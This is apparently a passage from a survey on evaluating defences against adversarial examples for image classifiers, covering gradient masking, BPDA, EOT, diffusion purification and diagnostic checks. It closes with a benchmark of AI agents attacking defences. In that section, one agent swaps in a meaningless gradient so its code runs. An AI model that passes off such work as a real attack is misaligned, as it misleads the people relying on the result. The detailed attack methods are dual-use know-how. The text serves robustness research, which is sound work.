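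Researchers have also combined filters with adversarial training, a stronger defence. Song and colleagues reported accuracies of up to 70% on CIFAR-10 when they combined PixelDefend with a simple form of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues combined it with Mądry's adversarial training and found no gain over adversarial training alone, which scored 47% in their tests. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered the score to 30%. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack that the encoding's developers used in training, which was too weak to make the network resistant to a stronger one.

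Other developers accepted the result. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Data-Specific Discretization* that attackers can circumvent essentially all filters that rely on gradient masking. Developers also began to design their own adaptive attacks, but these were often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by breaking thirteen later defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

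### Sabre and the misuse of BPDA

Developers can also make mistakes when coding the adaptive attack. Sabre, a defence that filters images before classification, appeared at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading security conference. Nicholas Carlini reviewed its claims in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024). One claim was an accuracy of over 60% on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.5. This is impossible because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and giving the same answer for every image is right for only about one digit in ten.

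The Sabre paper also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one. The researchers replied that the filter had removed noise from the pictures. Carlini answered that, if so, leaving the pictures unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the one they used.

Sabre looked robust because of a bug in its evaluation code. The code used BPDA, which replaces the filter's gradient with an approximation. The filter's own gradient was more useful, so the approximation misdirected the attack. When Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line, robust accuracy fell to 0% (*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, 2024).

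By Carlini's account, the authors replied that their first code release had been incomplete and published a new version. It added a step that rounds pixel values, which the paper hadn't described. The precision depends on the perturbation budget, and for 8/255 the formula in the code gives steps of 0.1, the same as in the example above. This time the attack needed BPDA but followed the rounding step's own gradient instead. Carlini added BPDA with another one-line change and broke the defence again.

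The authors said the missing details weren't fundamental to their method and had been left out for lack of space. Carlini objected that the details must be fundamental if the defence fails without the new component. The authors also said the defence needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. In late May 2024, they sent him a version with about 300 changed lines, and he broke it by disabling one line.

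The two bugs were opposite mistakes, so readers learn little about an evaluation just from knowing that it "used BPDA". For each component, the attacker has to check whether the component's own gradient or a substitute leads to more classification errors.

### When a narrower claim can hold

A filter can fail the standard test and still do the job its developers built it for. PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on every picture against all of Raju and Lipasti's sticker defences. This rules out any claim of general L∞ robustness, but the defences could still work against stickers, which leave most of the picture unchanged.

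Their best defence against stickers was the penalty on differences between neighbouring values, which held the adaptive attack to a 20% success rate. The ordinary sticker attack had a worst-case success rate of 17.5% against the network with this penalty, compared with 20% against an adversarially trained one. The network with the penalty was also more accurate on clean signs, at 85.6% compared with 77.9%.

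However, the evidence for this narrower claim is limited. The 20% success rate represents eight of only 40 attacked pictures. The adaptive attack also changed the pictures much less than the ordinary one, by an average of 4.4% of their L2 norm instead of 22.4%. Its objective included the defence's penalty, which may have kept the changes small. An attack that made better use of the sticker area might succeed more often.

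### Adding noise to a filter

Developers still propose filters, sometimes combined with noise. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each picture and then apply a bilateral filter several times, both during training and afterwards. They argue that the two steps have different weaknesses. Filtering fails when harmful pictures lie very close to the original, because it only shrinks the perturbation. Noise moves the picture in a random direction, which doesn't help if harmful pictures fill a wide region around the attacked one.

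The test used CIFAR-10, an ordinary network and a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the last column is for an attack that uses expectation over transformation (EOT) to account for the noise.

| Defence | Clean | Standard L∞ attack | EOT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
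| Noise, then bilateral filter | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 |

A bilateral filter is smooth, so an attacker can follow its gradient, and on its own it added almost no robustness in these tests. Combining it with noise helped more than the separate gains would suggest, even under expectation over transformation (EOT), which accounts for the noise when computing the attack. But about half of the combination's apparent robustness disappeared under that attack. The filter helped more on larger images from ten ImageNet classes, where it raised accuracy under the L∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 from 10.9% to 27.0%.

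Stalder and colleagues also added noise and filtering to adversarially trained networks. For one medium-sized network, the AutoAttack score rose from 61.60% to 68.56%, but it was only 63.68% when AutoAttack used EOT, a gain of about two points. Their largest model scored 74.32% under AutoAttack, slightly above Bartoldson's model (73.71%) but below the MeanSparse version of that model (75.28%). With EOT, it scored 73.00%, below both.

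They also designed a BPDA-based attack against their own defence. It computes adversarial examples on pictures that have gone through the bilateral filter but not the noise. Under every attack they tried, including this one, the defence still improved the accuracy of two adversarially trained networks by at least 5.5 points at the standard budget. They concluded that a substantial part of the gain is genuine, but acknowledged that the especially large gains at bigger budgets may come from gradient masking by the filter, because their own attack did not reproduce those gains.

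That attack may be too weak to settle the matter. On the ten-class ImageNet pictures, it was weaker than the standard L∞ attack against every version of the network, including the undefended one, where it left 16.1% accuracy instead of 10.9%. The largest model also applies the bilateral filter 100 times to each picture, enough for gradients to vanish even though each application is smooth. A more demanding test would use BPDA for the whole chain of filters and average over fresh noise at every step.

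## How should a randomised or generative purifier be scored?

With a randomised defence, such as the noisy filter that Stalder and colleagues tested, an attacked picture may get the right label on one run and the wrong label on the next. Each attacked picture therefore has a probability of being labelled correctly, and an evaluator has to decide how to turn these probabilities into one percentage. RobustBench excludes randomised models, which avoids this decision.

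### Four scores for the same defence

Suppose two defences each face 1,000 attacked pictures. Defence A labels each picture correctly with probability 0.9, independently on each run. Defence B always labels 900 of the pictures correctly and always mislabels the other 100.

| Score | What it counts | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | pictures labelled correctly on a single run | about 90% | 90% |
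| Average over runs | correct labels among all runs of all pictures | about 90% | 90% |
| Repeated submission | pictures labelled correctly on all of ten runs | about 35% | 90% |
| Majority vote | pictures labelled correctly on most of eleven runs | over 99.9% | 90% |

The 35% is 0.9 to the tenth power, the probability that ten submissions of the same attacked picture all fail. In the other 65% of cases, the attacker gets at least one wrong label. The average alone doesn't determine this score, since A and B have the same average but different scores.

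The one-run score suits a service that processes each image once and whose operator cares about the overall error rate. Averaging the score over several runs estimates the same rate with less random variation.

Repeated submission matters when an attacker needs only one success, as with a face recognition login that locks after ten attempts. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, advise evaluators to use at least as many runs as the attacker has attempts, because fewer runs tend to overestimate robustness. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, note that spam and phishing filters often put no limit on attempts. A picture that fools the classifier on 1% of runs has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts.

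A majority vote suits a service that can purify each picture many times. It helps only if most runs give the correct label. If an attack lowers the chance of a correct label on each run to 0.4 and there are two classes, a vote over eleven runs is right only about 25% of the time. The vote's result is also random, so an attacker can still benefit from resubmitting a picture.

### Averaging the gradient

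Attackers deal with the noise in the gradients through expectation over transformation (EOT). For N runs, the average is:

gradient ≈ (1/N) × sum over runs i of [ ∇L(f(gᵢ(x + δ)), y) ]

Here f is the classifier, gᵢ is the purifier with the random choices of run i, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the attacked image. The attacker takes a PGD step along this average, then draws new random choices for the next step.

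Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of +0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the right sign 54% of the time, an average over 20 runs 67% of the time, and an average over 100 runs 84% of the time. Halving the random error takes four times as many runs. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used 200 PGD steps with 20 samples each, or 4,000 gradients through the purifier per image.

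Even 20 samples may be too few to estimate the gradient. Kassis and his co-authors repeated the estimate for one CIFAR-10 picture 20 times at each number of samples they tested. The estimates kept getting closer to each other until the number of samples reached about 64. Earlier evaluations had typically used 10 to 20.

Sampling more runs doesn't help EOT if different runs have different weaknesses. Suppose brightening a pixel fools the classifier on half of the runs, and darkening it fools the classifier on the other half. The slopes cancel in the average, so EOT doesn't change the pixel, although changing it either way would succeed half the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues call this a gradient dilemma. Their attack, DiffHammer, estimates which runs share a weakness and gives those runs more weight. It sends the weighted average back through one representative run instead of all ten, which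 makes it about ten times faster.

### How DiffPure cleans a picture

The purifier at the centre of this research is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built from a diffusion model. This is an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure works as follows:

1. **Add noise.** Replace the picture x with √α × x + √(1 − α) × noise, where the noise is Gaussian and α sets its strength.
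2. **Remove noise.** Run the diffusion model's denoising steps from that noise level down to zero. Each step also makes a small random change.
3. **Classify.** Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

At the usual CIFAR-10 setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the −1 to 1 scale that diffusion models normally use. A perturbation of 8/255 becomes about 0.063 on that scale, so the noise is roughly five times as large. Denoising takes 100 steps.

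Nie and his co-authors proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. But too much noise destroys the images' content. When Lee and Kim increased the noise, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

The proof doesn't show that the purified picture is safe, because the two distributions get closer but don't necessarily become the same. The denoiser is also a neural network, which an attacker can manipulate. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack with accurate gradients makes the denoiser produce pictures that the classifier mislabels.

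Unlike adversarial training, DiffPure isn't tailored to a particular attack. Nie and colleagues reported that it beat adversarial training under AutoAttack by up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives their CIFAR-10 result as 70.64%.

### Four ways to get a gradient through the purifier

To compute a gradient in the ordinary way, software has to keep the intermediate values of every denoising step in memory. With 100 steps of a large network, this is usually more than a graphics card can hold. Attackers have four alternatives:

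| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | treats the purifier as if it returned its input | inaccurate if the purifier changes the picture a lot |
| Adjoint method | solves a second equation that runs through the denoising in reverse | numerical errors |
| Surrogate process | uses the gradient of a shorter run, for example 10 long steps instead of 100 | the gradient belongs to a slightly different purifier |
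| Checkpointing | stores the picture after each step and recomputes everything else when needed | exact in principle, but slow and easy to code wrongly |

BPDA is less effective against diffusion purifiers than against simple filters because, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains, the purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images.

Lee and Kim showed how much a purifier's score depends on the attack used. On 512 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA, 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients and 46.84% under PGD with surrogate gradients. AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD with EOT, leaving accuracy at 63.60%.

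A bad gradient can also hide how much a design choice weakens a defence. GDMP, a related purifier, compares the picture with the original input during denoising and steers it towards that input. In Lee and Kim's tests, accuracy under BPDA was about 75% with or without this guidance. Under the stronger attack, it was 38.44% without guidance and either 24.06% or 6.88% with it, depending on how GDMP measured similarity. Guidance probably preserves some of the perturbation along with the content.

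Checkpointing should give the exact gradient, but Kassis et al. report errors in all previous implementations. One error arose because rounding gave the code that recomputed the denoising steps slightly different time values from the code that first ran them, and the differences added up. On one CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's usual setting, the resulting error was as large as the gradient.

The worst case was MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute by default. Kassis and colleagues say the original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow. MimicDiffusion's developers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 classifier. When the attack included the missing gradients and used 128 EOT samples, a majority vote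 over 128 runs was right for 25.78% of the pictures, and only 2.73% were classified correctly in every run.

### What remained of DiffPure's score

The table shows later measurements of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the same classifier design, WideResNet-70-16.

| Evaluators | Pictures | EOT samples | Gradient | Counting rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | 512 | 20 | surrogate | one run | 51.13% |
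| Wang, Fu and colleagues | 512 | 10 | one representative run | average of ten runs | 42.54% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | 512 | 10 | one representative run | all ten runs correct | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 256 | 10 | checkpointing, corrected | majority of ten runs | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 256 | 10 | checkpointing, corrected | all ten runs correct | 17.19% |

The fall from 51% to 17% comes largely from requiring every run to be correct, rather than from better attacks. Kassis and his co-authors also measured accuracy on one run, using only ten attack steps, and got 48.05%. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, reports 45.83% for DiffPure with full gradients. One-run and average scores have stayed between about 43% and 51% since 2023, although the classifiers and attacks differ.

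Part of that drop would occur without an attack. On unmodified pictures, Wang, Fu and colleagues found that DiffPure was right on 90.98% of runs, but only 76.56% of the pictures had the correct label on all ten runs. The 22.66% should be compared with the 76.56%. Kassis and colleagues list their 17.19% beside a clean accuracy of 89.06%, which looks more like a one-run figure.

The "all ten" scores also reflect a harsher test than ten real submissions. Both teams checked ten runs at every step of the attack. Kassis and his co-authors stopped at the first success, and Wang, Fu and their co-authors kept the lowest result from any step. An attack with 100 steps therefore gives the defence up to 1,000 chances to fail. If the defence fails on a picture once in every 1,000 runs on average, ten submissions have a 1% chance of producing at least one failure, while 1,000 runs have a 63% chance.

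An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the final picture and then scoring it on new random runs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) scores its attacks on fresh noise in a test of AI agents that read web pages. With random noise added to a page, accuracy was 39.6% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 12.1% against one who did. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

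Researchers also disagree about whether EOT needs replacing. In the DiffHammer tests, DiffPure's average accuracy was 52.73% under ordinary PGD with EOT, ten points higher than under DiffHammer. Kassis and his co-authors attribute DiffHammer's apparent advantage to faulty gradients in the comparison. After they corrected the gradients, the results of DiffHammer and the standard attack differed by only three images out of 256 under majority voting. DiffHammer was clearly weaker than the standard attack on GDMP.

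However, when all ten runs had to be correct, DiffPure's accuracy was 10.16% under DiffHammer and 17.19% under the standard attack. That difference of 18 pictures out of 256 is more than sampling error alone would usually produce, although Kassis and colleagues dismiss such differences as random variation. An attack that concentrates on some of the runs may have an advantage when one wrong run is enough for it to succeed.

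The value of voting also depends on what it is compared with. Kassis and his co-authors call it a meaningful gain, since 39.45% is much better than 17.19%. Lee and Kim compared it with a single run and found that combining several runs improved clean accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same. Voting makes the defence more consistent, but there is little evidence that it makes the typical run safer.

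### Purification compared with adversarial training

Lee and Kim designed a purifier that runs eight rounds of purification, adding less noise in the early ones. It reached 55.82% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a smaller classifier, nine points more than DiffPure but about ten fewer than an adversarially trained network of the same design. On ImageNet it did slightly better than adversarial training, 42.15% against 39.11%, although the attack there had only 20 steps.

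Adding a diffusion purifier to an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Lee and Kim's attack from 69.03% to 58.24%, and to 52.97% when the purifier added more noise. The purified images may differ from those the network was trained to resist. Wang, Fu and colleagues also found that purification weakened adversarially trained networks in most of their tests.

### Have later purifiers held up better?

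Later work suggests much of the protection comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random choices as well as its weights. It concludes that these purifiers avoid effective attacks through randomness and do little to remove the perturbation. It proposes including adversarial perturbations when training the diffusion model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that purifiers more often weaken or redirect a perturbation than restore the original image.

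One response is to make the purifier deterministic, as *PurSAMERE* (2026) proposes. Submitting the same picture again then gives the same answer, which solves the counting problem. The paper's tests give the attacker full knowledge of the purifier, including the random seed, but the attack uses approximate gradients from BPDA, with 20 or 200 steps. Those gradients may be misleading if the purifier changes pictures as much as diffusion purifiers do.

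Other developers keep the randomness. *NADD* (2026) still follows Lee and Kim's protocol with 20 EOT samples, well below the 64 at which gradients settled in the DiffBreak test. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers exact gradients with less memory, which should reduce the need for approximations.

The strongest evidence for improvement comes from a different threat model. Kassis and co-authors designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which a purifier's noise masks less easily. The attack limits LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, instead of L∞ distance. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 runs.

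*TARO* (2026) reports that its purifier remained substantially more robust under this attack, while two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0%. The purifier also withstood adversarial images made against one of those two. This is a better result than DiffPure's, but TARO's own developers ran the test, and they used 20 EOT samples where Kassis and his co-authors had used 128.

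## How can one tell that an attack was too weak?

TARO's purifier withstood an attack that averaged over 20 samples per step, but that result alone can't show whether the purifier is strong or 20 samples were too few. Comparing several attacks on the same model can help, because their results must be consistent with each other in certain ways, and a weak attack often produces results that aren't.

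In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned the evaluation flaws they had seen most often into a checklist. They warn that a useless defence could pass every item, and that Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, does not satisfy all of them.

### Five checks on one set of results

Suppose a developer reports these results for a CIFAR-10 defence, with a budget of 8/255 unless the table gives another:

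| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 90% |
| 10,000 random changes per picture | 84% |
| FGSM | 58% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 62% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 55% |
| Square Attack | 41% |
| PGD, 40 steps, budget of 128/255 | 35% |

**Adding more steps should not change the result.** Here, doubling the number of PGD steps lowered accuracy by seven points, so 40 steps may still be too few. Carlini and his co-authors suggest doubling the number until the result stays the same. They say gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at this budget generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though researchers have occasionally needed a million. They add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. A stable result shows only that this attack has stopped improving, which also happens when the gradient is zero.

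**An attack with a very large budget should reduce accuracy to chance or lower.** At a budget of 128/255, the attacker can turn every picture the same grey, as with Sabre's MNIST claim, so true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 10%. An accuracy of 35% therefore proves that the attack missed some errors. With no limit, accuracy should reach zero. But an attack can pass this check and still be useless at 8/255, because some methods, such as painting every picture grey, work only at a large budget.

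An iterative attack should lower accuracy more than a single-step one. Single-step FGSM left 58% accuracy and 20-step PGD left 62%, which suggests a bad step size or a coding error in the PGD attack. Passing this check doesn't rule out gradient masking, because both attacks follow the same gradient and can both fail if it is misleading.

**White-box attacks should beat black-box ones.** In the table, Square Attack did 14 points better than PGD even though PGD had access to the weights, which is a strong sign of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, because those that only the black-box attack breaks can show where the gradient fails. RobustBench's reliability flag automates a version of this check.

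Comparing a white-box attack with black-box attacks won't show that it was too weak if the black-box attacks fail too, as Square Attack apparently did on MeanSparse. Many gradient-free attacks also fail against randomised models. Transfer attacks are an especially weak comparison. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

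**Random noise should not beat optimisation.** The table shows no such problem, but Tramèr and his co-authors found a defence that failed this check, a generative classifier, which labels a picture by measuring how well a model of each class can reproduce it. Standard gradient attacks had been ineffective, yet trying a few thousand random changes per picture reduced its MNIST accuracy to below 50%. The changes mattered little, because the classifier drew random numbers for each answer and mislabelled even unmodified pictures 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore succeed just by resubmitting the same picture.

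A classifier that survives random noise has passed a very easy test. If one change in a billion causes an error, a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of finding such a change.

When an attack fails, the evaluator can also simplify the defence until the attack works. For a randomised defence, the evaluator can fix the random choices to a single value. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall.

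The same approach works for other components. Tramèr and colleagues broke one defence by removing a step that passed its outputs through log(exp(y)). This step mathematically returns y unchanged, but it made the gradients numerically unstable.

### Six indicators of attack failure

The checks above compare final scores. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead look for problems inside each run and link each problem to a remedy:

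| Indicator | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | tiny random changes to the picture alter the loss by 10% or more on average | average over random changes |
| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that isn't one | return the best picture found |
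| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or longer ones |
| Transfer failure | the picture fools the substitute model but not the real defence | attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | use a different loss |

Silent success is a software error in which an attack succeeds but is recorded as a failure. For example, if PGD crosses the decision boundary at step 12 but drifts back by step 20, a program that returns only the last image records a failure. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

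One can check for incomplete optimisation by comparing the latest improvement in the best loss with the total improvement over the run. If the best loss has improved by 1.5 in total and by 0.03 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 2% of the improvement, so the attack should continue.

The table compares the percentage accuracy of seven defences, each tested on 100 pictures, under the developers' original attack, two ready-made versions of APGD, and an attack repaired using the indicators.

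| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

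Neither version of APGD was reliable on its own. The version using cross-entropy loss failed completely on defensive distillation, and the one using DLR loss failed on the detector. The repaired attack left at most 9% accuracy on every defence, though it wasn't always the strongest attack. None of the indicators was triggered, correctly, when PGD was run on an ordinary network, which had 0% accuracy under attack, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

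The test somewhat favoured the method, because Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose evaluations other researchers had already shown to be wrong. The last two remedies in the list also require a person to design a new loss or a better substitute.

A warning from the indicators doesn't measure how wrong a score is. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more recent defences, five of them from RobustBench. For all six, the attack failed on some pictures even with no limit on how much it could change them, so they called the evaluations unreliable. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so the attack clearly has a defect. But later attacks have barely lowered the scores of RobustBench's standard adversarially trained designs, so the defect may matter little when changes are limited to 8/255. The absence of warnings rules out only the failures that the indicators are designed to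 detect.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a test with a known answer. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the developer's own attack finds it. For each picture, the test works as follows:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last, so that whatever hinders the attack stays in place.
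2. Make many slightly changed copies of the picture, well within the budget, and at least one copy exactly at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the slightly changed copies in one class and the edge copies in another. Skip the picture if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the attack on this new classifier, starting from the original picture. The edge copy is an adversarial example within the budget, so a sound attack should find it or another one.
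5. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries, to check that the task isn't too easy.

The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

The filter that rounds to multiples of 0.1 shows why this works. For a single pixel value of 0.53 and a budget of 8/255, all copies within half the budget round to 0.5. The copy at the upper edge, 0.561, rounds to 0.6, so a new last layer can separate it from the others. Without BPDA, PGD gets a zero gradient and succeeds only if its random start is above 0.55, which happens 18% of the time. With BPDA, PGD moves the value upwards and always succeeds.

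This example also shows the purpose of step 5. Twenty random changes would succeed 98% of the time, so a test with one pixel value is too easy to be a good measure of an attack's strength. Random search is usually far less effective with thousands of values.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and for eleven of them the original attack failed the test. Nobody had previously broken two of these eleven defences. For one, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network keep updating some internal averages during the attack, which changed the network's behaviour. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score. The repaired attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

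The other unbroken defence was a detector, so the attack on it had to be tested in two versions. In the first, the planted example must escape detection. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version by luck, so in the second the attack must find an example that the detector flags. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut the reported accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

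Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the developers had set the attack to move away from the label the classifier predicted rather than the correct label, so when the classifier was already wrong about a picture, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this flaw because its new classifier labels every original picture correctly. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the task was too easy to expose the flaw.

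Evaluators can make the test harder by training the new layer to place its decision boundary closer to the planted example. For one defence, PGD had left the model with 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD with 8.16% and FAB with 0.71%. As the test became harder, PGD and Auto-PGD scored lower on it, while FAB's score stayed perfect. But even a good attack can fail a test that is too hard. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random search still does much worse.

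Four of the later attacks that had broken these defences also failed the test. An attack can therefore be strong enough to disprove a robustness claim but too weak to measure how much robustness remains. The test also needs changes for defences without a standard last layer, and these changes may be impossible for some designs.

### Designing an attack for one defence

These tests can show that an attack is too weak, but someone still has to design a stronger one. Tramèr and his co-authors found that developers often tested a new defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. Tramèr's group instead read each defence's paper and code, guessed why the existing attacks failed, tried the simplest attack that would test the guess, and revised it after each failure.

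One of their thirteen cases is a detector called The Odds are Odd. It assumes that random noise affects adversarial examples more than ordinary pictures. The detector compares the winning class's lead over each other class on the submitted picture with its average lead on noisy copies, and rejects the picture if the lead falls too much. Suppose it rejects any picture whose lead falls by more than 2:

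| Picture labelled "dog" | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Fall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph of a dog | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | accepted |
| Cat changed by PGD | 20.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | rejected |
| Cat changed by Carlini–Wagner | 0.1 | −3.0 | 3.1 | rejected |
| Cat changed by the adaptive attack | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | accepted |

Both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack leave traces. PGD makes the classifier unusually confident in the wrong label, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops so close to the boundary that noise easily changes the label. The developers also tried PGD with EOT, but it still made the classifier too confident.

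Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the changed picture needed an ordinary level of confidence and an ordinary response to noise. They took a real picture from another class, recorded its logits and used PGD to make the attacked picture's logits match them:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

where z gives the logits, x′ is the attacked picture and x_t is the real picture from the other class. This always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the attacked pictures when it used one type of noise and 10% when it used ten. The researchers then averaged this new objective over noisy copies, and detection fell to 0%. The developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at the same CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

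EOT worked here only after the researchers changed the objective. They suspect that matching logits would be less effective if the detector protected an adversarially trained classifier, because such classifiers make it harder to imitate another image's logits.

The k-winners-take-all defence makes the loss jump so often that running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture at each of 100 steps. This attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained version and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

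No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They add that breaking a defence shows its evaluation was inadequate, but that another version of the same idea might still improve robustness.

### A defence with several obstacles at once

Attack design becomes harder when a defence combines several ideas, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) do in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the defence has three parts:

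1. It makes copies of the picture at several resolutions. It shrinks each copy, adds random noise, enlarges it again and adds more noise. The code also makes other random changes, for example to contrast and colour.
2. It takes predictions from several layers inside the network.
3. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to be harder to manipulate than an average.

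The first part restricts which perturbations work. Suppose shrinking a picture averages each block of four pixels. Changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 brightness steps within a block cancel in the smaller copy, while a change of +8 to all four pixels remains +8. The attacker has to average over the noise to find a pattern that works at every resolution.

The rule that combines the outputs of several layers can also hide useful gradients. Suppose the lead of "dog" over "cat" in five layers is −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2. If the attacker raises the first lead from −3 to −2, the average rises by 0.2 but the median stays at −1, because its gradient with respect to that lead is zero. As with BPDA, the attacker can follow the gradient of the average while still using the median on the forward pass.

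The checks for simpler defences suggest testing a simplified model first. An evaluator can hold the noise fixed, replace CrossMax with an average, and confirm that the attack breaks this model, then restore the parts one at a time. If accuracy under attack jumps when one part returns, the evaluator should look for gradient masking in that part before concluding that it adds robustness. A standard AutoAttack score can't distinguish gradient masking from real robustness.

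### Can AI agents do the work?

AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, measures how well AI agents can break defences. It contains 51 defence implementations from 46 research papers, plus 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return adversarial versions of the pictures within the perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defence's robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

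Even a perfect attack may not succeed on every image, because some defences work. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, for example, keeps slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so a rule that required 100% success would class AutoAttack as too weak.

The first results appeared in March 2025, and Carlini and colleagues updated them that July:

| Attacker | Teaching versions broken | Research code broken |
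|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Success on tidy teaching code did not predict success on research code well. Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defences in the research code. The 13% figure is slightly uncertain because the March paper gives Sonnet 3.5's count as six of 51 in one place and nine in another.

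The March agents worked through four stages, which show where they got stuck. Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, and made FGSM work on 13 and PGD on 11. One agent replaced a component that had no gradient with one whose gradient came from summing the input pixels. The code ran, but the gradient was useless for finding adversarial examples.

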